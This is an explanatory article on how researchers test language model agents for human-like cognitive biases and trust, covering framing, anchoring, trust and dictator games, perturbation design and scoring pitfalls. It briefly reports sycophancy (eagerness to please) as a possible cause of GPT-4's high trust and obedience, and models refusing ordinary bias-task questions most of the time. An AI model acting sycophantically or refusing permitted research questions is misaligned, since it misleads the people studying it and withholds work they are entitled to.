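# Robustness of human-like biases and trust in language model agents

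## Cognitive biases, trust games and language model agents

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer questions from psychology experiments much as people do. The wording of a choice sways their answers, irrelevant numbers shift their estimates, and they send money to strangers in economic games. Much of the research on these patterns concerns language model agents, which are language models set up to make decisions or take actions, alone or with others, often with a persona, a memory or tools. Experiments on these agents borrow heavily from earlier research on cognitive biases and trust games in people.

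### Agents and why their answers vary

Fields use the word "agent" differently. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reserves it for AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. Simulation research uses the word more broadly. The agents in *The Energy Society* (2026), a study of cooperation under survival pressure, read observations in ordinary language, keep a history of events, exchange messages and select actions. A model that plays one round of an economic game as an invented person is also called an agent in this research.

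That invented person is the agent's persona, a description of a person or character that the experimenter tells the agent to adopt. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one word in a personality description can fundamentally change how an agent acts.

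An agent's behaviour also depends on how developers trained its underlying model. They first train the model to predict text, much of it written by people. They then shape how it responds through further training, called post-training, which includes training on human ratings of its answers. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, consider it likely that human biases enter throughout this process, since people supply the text, the instructions and the ratings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, rely on both. A result from a 2024 model may therefore not hold for its successors.

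Even a single agent can give different answers to the same question. To produce text, a model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Each token's probability is proportional to e^(s/T), where s is its score and T is the temperature. Suppose an agent must name a sum of money, the only possible tokens are "5" and "10", and "5" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, the agent answers "10" about 27% of the time. At 0.05, it answers "10" about once in 500 million draws.

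Experimenters choose the temperature to suit their purpose. Xie and colleagues used 1 to get varied decisions, while Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, used 0.05 to make their results repeatable. In practice, some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines attributes this mainly to server load, which affects how many requests a server handles together. That number affects the order in which the server adds up numbers, and so how the results are rounded. A single answer is therefore weak evidence, and a difference between two wordings counts only if it is larger than the differences among an agent's repeated answers to the same wording.

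### The disease problem and anchoring

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not matter, such as the wording of a choice. The standard example is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman gave to students in Stanford and British Columbia in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). A first group of 152 students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option.

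A second group, of 155 people, read the same story with the programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although 400 deaths out of 600 is the same outcome as 200 lives saved.

Either choice is reasonable in itself, because the expected number of survivors is 200 under every option and people may reasonably like or dislike gambling with lives. The gap of 50 percentage points between the groups reveals the bias, because no consistent set of preferences would produce it. Research on agents relies on the same kind of comparison. The bias effect is the difference in an agent's answers between the two conditions of a bias experiment, which here describe the outcomes as lives saved or as deaths.

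Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, and that each additional unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. Saving 600 lives seems less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Similarly, 600 deaths seem less than 1.5 times as bad as 400, so people prefer a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths to 400 certain deaths. Describing the outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved shifts the reference point from "everyone dies" to "nobody dies". The same pattern appeared in a problem about money, where 84% of respondents preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750.

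Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to stay close to a starting number. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that received the number 10, and 45 in the group that received 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High-school students with five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, which equals 40,320, gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512.

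Because these experiments consist almost entirely of text, researchers can give them to an agent with few changes, but those changes can matter. In one anchoring test by Malberg and colleagues, the agent plays a marketing manager who chooses what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. A second version also asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects had watched a wheel produce their number, but this test doesn't explain where the 87% comes from, so a sensible reader might take it as a hint about what is normal. In that case, some movement towards it would not be a bias.

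### The trust game and the dictator game

The trust game goes back to an experiment that the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995 under the name "investment game". The first player has $10 and sends any part of it, N, to an anonymous second player. The experimenter triples the money on the way, so the second player receives 3N and then decides how much to return. Say the first player sends $6. The second receives $18 and returns $9. The first player ends with $13 and the second with $9, whereas without the transfer they would have had $10 and nothing. (In the original experiment the second player also started with $10, which does not change the reasoning.)

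If both players were purely selfish, the second would keep all the money received, because the two are strangers who will not play again and returning any of it would bring no benefit. The first player would foresee this and send nothing, so the pair would miss the chance to turn $10 into $30.

EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* reports that 30 of 32 first players in the 1995 experiment sent money, and the average amount sent was $5.16. On average, they got back slightly less than they had sent, but returns varied widely. Of the 28 second players whose partners sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent.

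The first player in a trust game may send money out of generosity, without expecting anything back, so the amount sent is an imperfect measure of trust. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, separated the two motives with a dictator game, which has the same rules except that the second player cannot return anything. The 30 first players in this version sent an average of $3.63, and 19 of them sent something. The 32 first players in the trust game sent an average of $5.97. Cox counts as trust only the amount sent beyond what a player would want to give if nothing could come back. By that standard, about three-fifths of the average transfer in the trust game was generosity, and the remaining $2.34 was trust. Experiments with people or agents that report only the amount sent in a trust game cannot separate the two.

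The subtraction assumes that players bring the same preferences to both games. A referee of Cox's paper doubted this, suggesting that each game might evoke its own norm of fairness and its own rule of thumb, and Cox left the question to later work. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the design online with participants in the United States, who again sent less when nothing could be returned. Cox had also found that second players return more when the first player chose to send the money than when they receive the same sum automatically, but this difference was not significant in the new experiment. The human evidence is therefore stronger for what first players send than for why second players give money back, and a claim that agents "reciprocate like humans" is subject to the same uncertainty.

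### Three meanings of trust

Xie and colleagues define trust as the intention to put one's own interest at risk because one expects well of others. They gave both games to agents and found that most agents sent money. The games measure trust by the money put at risk, while a questionnaire records a stated rating, for instance of how far one can trust most people. The two measures may disagree. In *The Preference Survey Module*, Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) tested whether the survey answers of students in Tehran on trust, altruism and reciprocity predict their behaviour in the corresponding games, and found mixed results.

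Similarly, asking agents about trust is a poor substitute for observing how much they send in a trust game, because their answers and behavior do not always agree. Mannekote and colleagues asked three models how a trait such as education or openness to experience would affect a person's trust, then had the models play the first player as people with those traits. For openness, the predicted ranking exactly matched the ranking of the amounts sent, in all three models and however the question was asked. For education, the two rankings were negatively correlated in every case, though sometimes only weakly.

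The third meaning of trust is acting on what someone says. An agent trusts in this sense when it deletes a file because another agent said the file was a duplicate. The human counterpart is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a tendency to trust the output of AI systems without sufficient scrutiny. The standard trust game does not measure this kind of trust, since the first player receives no claim to believe or check. A large transfer to a stranger is therefore no evidence that the agent would believe the stranger's lies or take the stranger's good advice.

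### Which sensitivities do agents share with people?

The stability of these patterns matters to social scientists who use agents in place of human subjects. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) presents such experiments as a cheaper and faster way to develop theories of human behaviour, but cautions that the simulations do not always match people. If a simulated finding disappears when the experimenter rephrases the instructions, it was an effect of the original wording. Stability also matters to companies that deploy agents. If an agent negotiates purchases with little supervision and anchors on the first price it reads, any supplier who opens high gains an advantage. People who run online surveys need to know whether a respondent is a person, and a bias can help them only if agents and people differ in it and the difference persists when the prompt changes.

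Rewording a question and checking whether the answer stays the same cannot show whether a human-like bias is robust, because a bias is itself a sensitivity to wording. An agent that gave the same answer to both versions of the disease problem would be more consistent than Tversky and Kahneman's students, and therefore less like them.

Human sensitivity to wording is selective. Describing outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved moved choices by 50 percentage points. But when Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing changed how they presented the information in the trust game, and used a questionnaire to prompt strategic thinking, none of their versions reduced the amounts that people sent, which surprised the researchers. Researchers therefore have to ask which sensitivities an agent shares with people. An agent might reproduce the 50-point gap on the original disease problem but lose it when the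 story concerns money, where people still show it. It might also show the gap after the numbers have been edited to make one programme plainly better, when people should pick that programme. Either result would suggest that the agent is responding to a famous passage of text. By contrast, if a new persona raises the share of certain choices from 72% to 90% under one wording and from 22% to 40% under the other, it has changed the agent's answers under both wordings, but the bias effect is still 50 points.

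## How perturbation experiments are designed and scored

In a perturbation experiment, researchers change an agent's input, prompt or context (the perturbation) and check whether its behaviour changes. To tell whether the agent shares a sensitivity with people, they also need to know how people respond to the same change.

### Three kinds of perturbation

A control perturbation is a change to the prompt that doesn't alter people's answers, typically a typo or a new layout. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) gives the example of a question about trust in one's family, in which "tell me" becomes "zell me" and "group" becomes "froup". People read past such typos, so an agent whose answers change is reacting to something people ignore.

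An edit that seems harmless may still affect how people answer, which makes it a poor control. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reverses the list of answer options, which leaves the question and the options unchanged, and rewrites bulleted personas as sentences, then counts how often models change their answers. But people tend to favour early options in a list they read and late ones in a list they hear, so Rupprecht and colleagues use the same reversal to test for bias. Paraphrasing can also change the meaning. The best evidence that an edit is harmless comes from people who have answered both versions, as in the trust games of Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing, where presenting the information in new ways did not reduce the amounts sent.

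A meaning-changing rewording keeps most of the words but changes what the text says, so people's answers should change. For example, if the first programme in the disease problem saves 400 people for certain instead of 200, it becomes far better than a one-third chance of saving 600. An agent that still divides its choices as Tversky and Kahneman's students did has missed the new number. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) cites an example from a false-belief test, which asks what a character who lacks some information will think. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time when the story put an object in a box, and never when the story put it on the box. An object on a box is in plain view, which changes the correct answer, so GPT-4 was probably not sensitive enough to the wording, although Lin lists the result among failures under subtle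 rephrasing.

A context change alters the agent's situation, meaning its persona, history, partner or the surrounding text, but keeps the question the same. People respond to some context changes and not to others, so researchers need data from people in the same situation and should not rely on intuition. In Milgram's obedience experiment, for example, an experimenter orders the participant to give electric shocks to a learner. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) reports that in simulated versions, models with a highly agreeable persona disobeyed much earlier than models with no persona. One might expect agreeable people to obey for longer, but we cannot tell from this result alone whether the models departed from human behaviour or that expectation is wrong.

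### From answers to bias effects

A new persona can change an agent's answers and leave its bias intact. To tell a robust answer from a robust bias, the researcher has to calculate the bias effect separately under each perturbation p:

E(p) = P(choice | condition 1, p) − P(choice | condition 2, p)

In the disease problem, the choice is the certain programme, the conditions describe outcomes as either lives saved or deaths, and P is the share of runs in which the agent chooses that programme. When agents give estimates or sums of money, averages replace shares. The bias is robust across a stated set of perturbations if E(p) keeps the same sign and roughly the same size throughout the set.

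The researcher should decide in advance what "roughly" means, and allow for chance. With 50 runs per condition and shares near 72% and 22%, the 95% margin of error on E(p) is about 17 percentage points, so a fall from 50 to 40 may be noise. E(p) can also shrink because shares cannot exceed 100%. If a persona raises the certain programme's share to 98% under one wording and 80% under the other, E(p) falls to 18 points partly because the first share could not rise much further.

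A stable E(p) is human-like only where people's own bias effect is stable. E(p) should stay stable under control perturbations. It should fall to about zero if the first programme saves 400 people for certain, because sensible people would then choose that programme under both wordings. Under a context change, the benchmark is the E(p) people show in that context.

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent answers five rewordings of the disease problem, with 100 runs per wording in each condition. All five rewordings are control perturbations.

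| Rewording | Certain choice, lives saved | Certain choice, deaths | E(p), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plan" replaces "programme" | 97% | 2% | +95 |
| Two typos | 96% | 1% | +95 |
| Options as bullet points | 92% | 2% | +90 |
| Options labelled 1 and 2 | 40% | 50% | −10 |
| Full paraphrase | 35% | 55% | −20 |
| Average | 72% | 22% | +50 |

The averages match the results from Tversky and Kahneman's students to the percentage point, but no single rewording produces an effect near 50 points. Three produce a bias almost twice the human size, and two produce a small bias in the opposite direction. Reporting only the averages would therefore suggest a human-like bias that none of the rewordings produced.

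Some published scores measure the robustness of answers rather than E(p). Rupprecht and colleagues asked each question 25 times in its original form and 25 times under each perturbation, and counted a model as fully robust on a question if the two sets of answers had exactly the same distribution. The two most robust models often passed on more than half of the questions, while the smallest passed on fewer than 5% on average. This score also penalises randomness. An agent that ignores typos and flips a fair coin between two options would produce identical counts in only about 11% of comparisons. The smaller models also varied more when they answered the same prompt repeatedly, so part of their apparent sensitivity may be sampling noise.

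In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) scored 45 models by the share of answers that fit a bias, without subtracting the share in a second condition. One of their illustrations offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as framing bias, because the first surgeon's success rate is 89%. An agent that chose at random would therefore count as biased half the time. In another, preferring a sure 100 coins to a gamble worth 150 on average counts as a bias, although a risk-averse person could reasonably take the sure 100. Knipper and colleagues found bias-consistent answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, but these percentages are not comparable with the 50-point gap between conditions among Tversky and Kahneman's students.

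### Survey experiments on older and newer models

Tjuatja and colleagues set the pattern for this research in 2023 by testing language models for five biases that people show in surveys. These are acquiescence, which is the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts, and sensitivity to the order of the options, the choice between "allow" and "forbid", the inclusion of a "don't know" option and the inclusion of a middle option on a scale. The researchers used 2,578 pairs of original and modified questions and drew 50 answers to each question from nine models. In one pair testing acquiescence, the original question asked whether respondents were more sharers or receivers of news on social media. The modified version asked whether they wouldn't say they were more of a sharer, with "yes" and "no" as the options. An acquiescent respondent would choose "yes" more often than "sharer".

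The study also included three control perturbations: typos, swapped letters and scrambled letters within words. If a few misspellings change a model's answers as much as the phrase "wouldn't you say" does, the phrase's effect is weak evidence of acquiescence.

No model matched people on all five biases, and some answers moved significantly in the opposite direction. All nine models also changed their answers under the control perturbations. Training on human ratings made models less like human survey respondents. It made them less sensitive to the edits that sway people, and their control effects were on average 81% larger than those of base models, which have only learned to predict text.

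These were Llama 2 models and OpenAI models of the same period, so the figures are out of date. The closest follow-up studies changed the questions as well as the models. Rupprecht and colleagues asked nine models, most of them from 2024, 62 questions from the World Values Survey and applied ten perturbations. All nine chose an option more often when it came last instead of first, with increases ranging from 5% to more than twentyfold. People tend to do the same when they hear a list, but they tend to favor the first options when they read one. Reversing the options also moved "don't know" from the end of the list to the front and made the option numbers run downwards, so position was not the only thing that changed.

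Measured acquiescence can depend heavily on which question forms are compared. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that "wouldn't you say" is ambiguous, since a "yes" or "no" to a negative question does not always show whether the speaker agrees. Braun asked five models about legal texts in several forms, including "Do you agree that...?", "Do you disagree that...?" and a neutral choice between two options. In English, all five models gave fewer answers equivalent to "no" when offered the neutral choice than when asked a plain yes/no question. "No" was also common in response to "Do you disagree that...?", so Braun concluded that the models lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

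For that last question, however, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the models had chosen the second option in the neutral version, although a "no" to "Do you disagree?" is equivalent to the first option. In all five models, "no" was rarer than the first option had been in the neutral version. One can also compare the two agreement questions directly. A consistent respondent says "no" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half of all the answers should be "no". In Braun's English counts, GPT-4o said "no" 51% of the time, but the other four models did so only 35% to 40% of the time. Those four said "yes" to both questions more often than "no" to both, as acquiescence would produce, although overlooking the "dis" in "disagree" might have the same effect.

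*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current models, including reasoning models, still have extreme leanings, some toward "yes" and others toward "no". The average bias across such models could be close to zero even if every model were heavily biased. The benchmark's scoring does not reward these leanings, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 0 regardless of how many of the inferences are valid.

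### Errors in sampling and counting

When a researcher draws 1,000 answers from one model, they all come from the same trained network. If they also share a prompt, they share any quirks in its wording. Treating them as answers from 1,000 separate participants is pseudoreplication, a statistical error that makes results look far more certain than they are.

The invented table has 500 runs per condition. If each run were treated as a participant, the average effect would be 50 points with a 95% margin of error of about 5. But the researcher wants to generalise to other wordings and has tried only five. Calculated from the five values of E(p), the margin is about 74 points, so even the sign of the average effect is uncertain. More runs of the same five texts would shrink the first margin but barely affect the second. Lin recommends either averaging the runs within each independent unit, which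 may be a prompt or a model, or using a statistical method that allows for the grouping. With fewer than five models, he advises treating the results as a description of those models only.

Many experiments use just one prompt per condition, a limitation Braun acknowledges in his own. The bias effect then can't be separated from the effects of incidental wording and formatting in the two prompts, which can be large. According to Lin, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences previously reported in GPT models. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, combined three paraphrases of the instructions with ten layouts to get 30 versions of each task. In a bias experiment, every version should appear in both conditions, so that the two texts behind each E(p) differ only in the feature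 under test.

De Langis and colleagues also recorded the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, which can reveal an effect even when the answer stays the same. In one task, models had to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore its neighbours. Even when the models responded correctly, they tended to give the correct answer a lower probability if the neighbouring letters called for the other response. The researchers left out reasoning models because the method requires access to probabilities at specific points in the response.

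Discarding refusals and invalid answers distorts results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent always answers the disease problem when it mentions lives saved, and chooses the certain programme in 72 of 100 runs. When the problem mentions deaths, the agent refuses 60 times, chooses the certain programme 22 times and gambles 18 times. If researchers count only valid answers, the certain programme's share falls to 55%, and the apparent bias effect is 17 points. If they keep refusals in the total, the effect is 50 points. Neither number is correct, since nobody knows what the agent would have chosen in the 60 runs it refused. Readers can see this problem only if researchers report the refusal rate for each condition.

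Invalid answers and refusals can be common. In the survey experiments by Rupprecht and colleagues, 96% of interviews produced a valid answer on average, but Qwen2.5-7B failed to give a valid answer on the scale in 91.3% of cases when the questions concerned elections. In *Just Be Human* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash, a current model, declined to answer one bias task directly in 90% of first attempts, and the researchers resampled until they had 200 valid answers. They were testing whether a detector could tell models from people by their biases, and refusals would have made that trivial. But those 200 answers are a misleading sample of how the model normally behaves. Knipper and colleagues include unrelated answers in the total but count only biased ones against the model, so a model that changes the subject appears to resist bias.

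The disease problem appears in textbooks and many articles, so a model that has seen it in training may reproduce the published result without any general tendency to react to gains and losses. Lin therefore advises against reusing classic items word for word. Researchers can instead write parallel versions with the same structure and different wording. If the model's answers differ systematically between these versions, this suggests that it is retrieving a remembered text. Knipper and colleagues generated 25 variants from each of 220 templates by filling in new occupations, objects and numbers. This protects against memorised sentences, though a model could still recognise the structure of a familiar puzzle.

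### Edits that change what the model infers

Even a well-chosen pair of conditions can differ in more than the researcher intended. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to play a customer who sees a grocery product at a given price. They used 40 products and 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the normal price. When they asked the model to fill in the price the customer last paid, it gave higher amounts at higher current prices. Its answers for a competing product's price and the number of days until expiry also rose with the current price.

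In an experiment with people, the price shown to participants can't change what they bought in the past, and random assignment ensures that those who see a high price have, on average, the same history as those who see a low one. A simulated customer has no history until the model infers one from the prompt, which includes the price. Changing the price therefore also changes the customer and the shop that the model infers.

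This severely affected the results. Among 991 people, purchases fell as the price rose, but in the simulation they first rose and then fell, even after the researchers excluded the price of zero. In the notation of causal inference, the researchers wanted P(Y | do(D)), the probability of a purchase Y if someone sets the price to D. But the prompt could equally be read as a request for P(Y | D), the probability of a purchase where the price happens to be D, perhaps because the shop is expensive. The two questions have different correct answers but the same prompt, so even a perfect model could not answer both correctly.

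The obvious remedy, stating the missing facts, has side effects. When Gui and Toubia fixed the competitor's price in a Coca-Cola example, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and refused whenever it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive, and mentioning the competitor's price had given it too much weight. In another test, as they expanded each customer's description from 14 characteristics to 30, the simulation's errors fell and then grew again.

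Their preferred solution is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price is chosen at random and the range it comes from. This made predictions more accurate in every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between predicted and actual purchase rates fell from 53 to 40 percentage points. But the new prompt also told the model to be an expert in predicting customers instead of a customer, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from describing the experiment.

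The remedy suits researchers who want to predict what people will do. It suits tests of an agent's own biases less well, because an agent told that the price is random is not in the same situation as one that encounters a price during a task. Gui and Toubia's fill-in questions are more useful for those tests. A researcher can ask in separate runs what the agent assumes about unstated facts under each condition, and rewrite any pair of conditions in which the assumptions differ. In the anchoring test by Malberg and colleagues, for example, a researcher could ask what share of the budget is normal in the company. If agents that had seen the 87% named a higher figure than those that hadn't, they might have been treating the 87% as information.

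## The view that the resemblance to people is real and usable

Some researchers hold that language model agents resemble people closely enough to stand in for them in experiments. Much of the text that a model learns to predict records what people chose and why. They argue that to predict this text, the model has to pick up regularities in human choice, including biases, and that these should reappear when it plays a person. A model might match people on one famous experiment by luck or because it memorized the results, but agreement across dozens of different tasks is harder to explain unless the model has learned something general about people.

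Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They cite a test on 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects, after a correction for measurement error. (A treatment effect is the difference an experiment's manipulation makes, such as a bias effect.) In another study they cite, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to an agent, which answered survey questions in that person's place. The agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the agents would match 68%.

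Anthis and colleagues recommend simulation for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false positives, and they expect wider use as models improve. They also name five obstacles: answers that vary too little, errors about particular social groups, sycophancy (eagerness to please), human-like results from non-human mechanisms, and failures in unfamiliar situations. To reduce sycophancy, they suggest asking the model to predict people's behaviour as an expert would, instead of playing a person. That may well improve the forecasts, but a model can forecast that people will anchor without anchoring in its own decisions, so evidence about an agent's own biases has to come from the choices it makes.

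### Six trust games

The most detailed evidence on trust comes from Xie and colleagues. They gave 53 personas to GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5 and open models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. They prompted each agent to forget that it was an AI model and to behave as the character. Agents wrote out their beliefs, desires and intentions before deciding. The researchers compared the agents' behavior with results from earlier experiments with people.

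| | People | GPT-4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average sent in the trust game | $6.0 | $6.9 |
| Average sent in the dictator game | $3.6 | $6.3 |
| Gap | $2.4 | $0.6 |
| Took a risk on another player | 54% | 72% |
| Took an equal risk on a gamble | 29% | 21% |
| Gap | 25 points | 51 points |

Both of GPT-4's gaps are in the same direction as people's, and Xie and colleagues conclude that its trust behaviour is highly aligned with that of humans. But the gaps differ greatly in size. By Cox's subtraction, trust accounts for about 40% of what people send in the trust game but only 9% of what GPT-4 sends. GPT-4 sends a similar total mainly because it is much more generous. Its $0.6 gap was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 in a one-tailed test), and five of the nine models showed no significant gap.

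Xie and colleagues turned the trust game into a dictator game by deleting the words about returning money, but they did not tell the agents that the other player could not return any. Some agents may have assumed that money could still come back, which may have narrowed the gap between the two games.

The lower half of the table compares two versions of a choice between a sure $5 and a 46% chance of $10. The outcome of the risk depends on another player's decision in one version and on chance in the other. Xie and colleagues interpret the gap in risk-taking between the versions as a preference for taking risks on people. But the other player gets nothing if the agent takes the sure $5, and $10 or $20 if the agent takes the risk. A generous agent would therefore take the risk more often with another player, however reliable it judges people to be. Generosity could explain why GPT-4's gap is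 too large here and too small between the trust and dictator games.

Two further games tested how players respond to risk. If the first player declines to trust, both players get $10. If the first player trusts, there is a probability p that each gets $15, and otherwise the first player gets $8 and the other $22. Someone who cares only about their own average earnings should trust when p is above 2/7, or about 29%, because 15p + 8(1 − p) is then greater than 10. More GPT-4 agents trusted as p rose, and their curve was closer to people's than any other model's. Vicuna-13b showed no such trend. GPT-4's trend is good evidence that it understood the odds, but any player who understands them would trust more as p rises, with or without a human attitude to risk.

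Finally, 16 pairs of agents played the trust game over several rounds. Xie and colleagues looked for three patterns they had seen in human data: the second player usually returned more than the first had sent, the proportion returned stayed stable, and the amounts did not fluctuate often. Each pattern appeared in at least 14 of the 16 GPT-4 pairs, but in only 7 to 10 of the GPT-3.5 pairs. But the test is easy to pass, because a program that always sends $5, paired with one that always returns half of what it receives, would show all three patterns.

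### Changing the partner, the orders and the reasoning

Xie and colleagues also varied how they described the other player in the trust game. On average, GPT-4 sent $0.55 more than in the unmodified game when the other player was described as female, and $0.21 less when the player was described as male. The $0.76 difference between female and male partners is larger than the $0.6 difference between the trust and dictator games.

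Most models sent more to a human than to another language model. Vicuna-33b, for instance, sent $0.40 more than before to a human and $0.84 less to a model. But the two prompts differed in more than the partner. For the human partner, the researchers added a sentence to the persona stating that the other player was a real person. For the AI partner, they rewrote the game's instructions and called the partner "a complicated LLM", and the word "complicated" alone might make an agent more cautious.

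In another test, the researchers told some agents that they "need to" trust their partner and others that they "must not". Most models obeyed the order not to trust, but only a few, including GPT-4, obeyed both orders. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 sent $1.26 less when told not to trust. Xie and colleagues conclude that trust is easier to undermine than to enhance, and warn that malicious actors could exploit this. However, "must not" is a stronger order than "need to", which can be read as advice. GPT-4 was also sending $6.9 out of $10 before either order, so the amount could fall further than it could rise.

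Anthis and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain both GPT-4's high trust and its obedience to these orders, which they contrast with human behaviour. Xie and colleagues did not give the orders to people, so their experiment cannot show how differently people would respond.

Asking agents to think step by step changed how much most models transferred, but GPT-4's transfers rose by only $0.02. The agents already wrote out their reasoning, so the extra instruction may have added little.

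All these results concern the amount sent. Xie and colleagues did not report dictator game results under the same changes, so we cannot tell whether, for instance, the agents trusted a female partner more or were only more generous to her.

### A Turing test for behaviour

GPT-4's average transfer was close to people's, but groups with similar averages can behave very differently. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared whole distributions of choices. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play six games, 30 times in each role, and used the choices of 88,595 people, mostly students, as the benchmark. For each role, they repeatedly drew one of the model's moves and one person's move at random and checked which was more common among people. GPT-4's move was more common in 45.2% of draws and less common in 31.3%, and the rest were ties. When they compared two random people in this way,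 each person's move was the more common one 39.5% of the time. By this standard, GPT-4 passed the test and GPT-3.5 failed.

GPT-4 did badly as the first player in the trust game. Its move was more typical than a person's in 24.8% of draws and less typical in 65.2%. It generally invested half of its money, whereas people tended towards one extreme or the other. GPT-4 had sent 69% on average with Xie and colleagues' personas, so the amount seems to depend on the set-up.

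The test rewards making the most common human choice, not reproducing the range of choices people make. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect, 45.1% of people cooperated and the rest defected. A program that always defected would beat every cooperator in the test and tie with every defector. It would score better than real people do, although no large group of people all make the same choice. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot that always made the most common human move would always win or tie. GPT-4 failed the test in this game because it cooperated 91.7% of the time.

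Both models' choices varied less than people's. This may be expected when one model is compared with thousands of people, but it matters if the model is meant to represent a population. Anthis and colleagues describe a more extreme case. In one game, players request between 11 and 20 points and receive what they request, and a player who requests exactly one point less than the opponent gets 20 more. Models nearly always requested 19 or 20, while people's requests varied widely around a median of 17.

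Mei and colleagues also estimated how much weight players put on their own earnings, by finding the value of b for which their choices came closest to maximising

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

Across the games, the best-fitting value of b was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people. A player with b = 0.5 values a partner's dollar as much as its own. Since money triples in both the trust game and the dictator game, such a player has the same reason to send it whether or not any comes back. This fits the small gap that Xie and colleagues found in GPT-4. But the estimate changed with the game. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, the best-fitting value was 1, which means pure selfishness.

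Giving GPT-4 a different role also changed its behaviour. As the responder in the ultimatum game, it would usually accept $1 out of $100 when told to act as a mathematician, but usually demanded $50 when told to act as a legislator. Mei and colleagues call this part of their work far from systematic, and they did not compare these changes with changes in people's behaviour. A persona can also matter in conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, interrogators talked to a person and an AI and judged which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time when it had a persona prompt, and 36% of the time when it did not.

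### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Ordinary models pick up human behaviour as a by-product of learning from text, but Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur directly on human choices. They converted 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, into text and used it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The training counted only errors in predicting the participants' responses, so the model was not trained to reproduce the instructions. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of their number.

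They then tested Centaur on participants held back from training. The score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%. The original Llama scored 0.58 (56%), and a set of cognitive models built for particular tasks scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment.

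Even without fine-tuning, Llama came close to the specialised models, which supports the idea that a model learns a good deal about human choice from text. Its improvement after fine-tuning suggests that it had not learned everything from text. The accuracy of Centaur, the fine-tuned version, is therefore a poor guide to how closely an ordinary agent resembles people.

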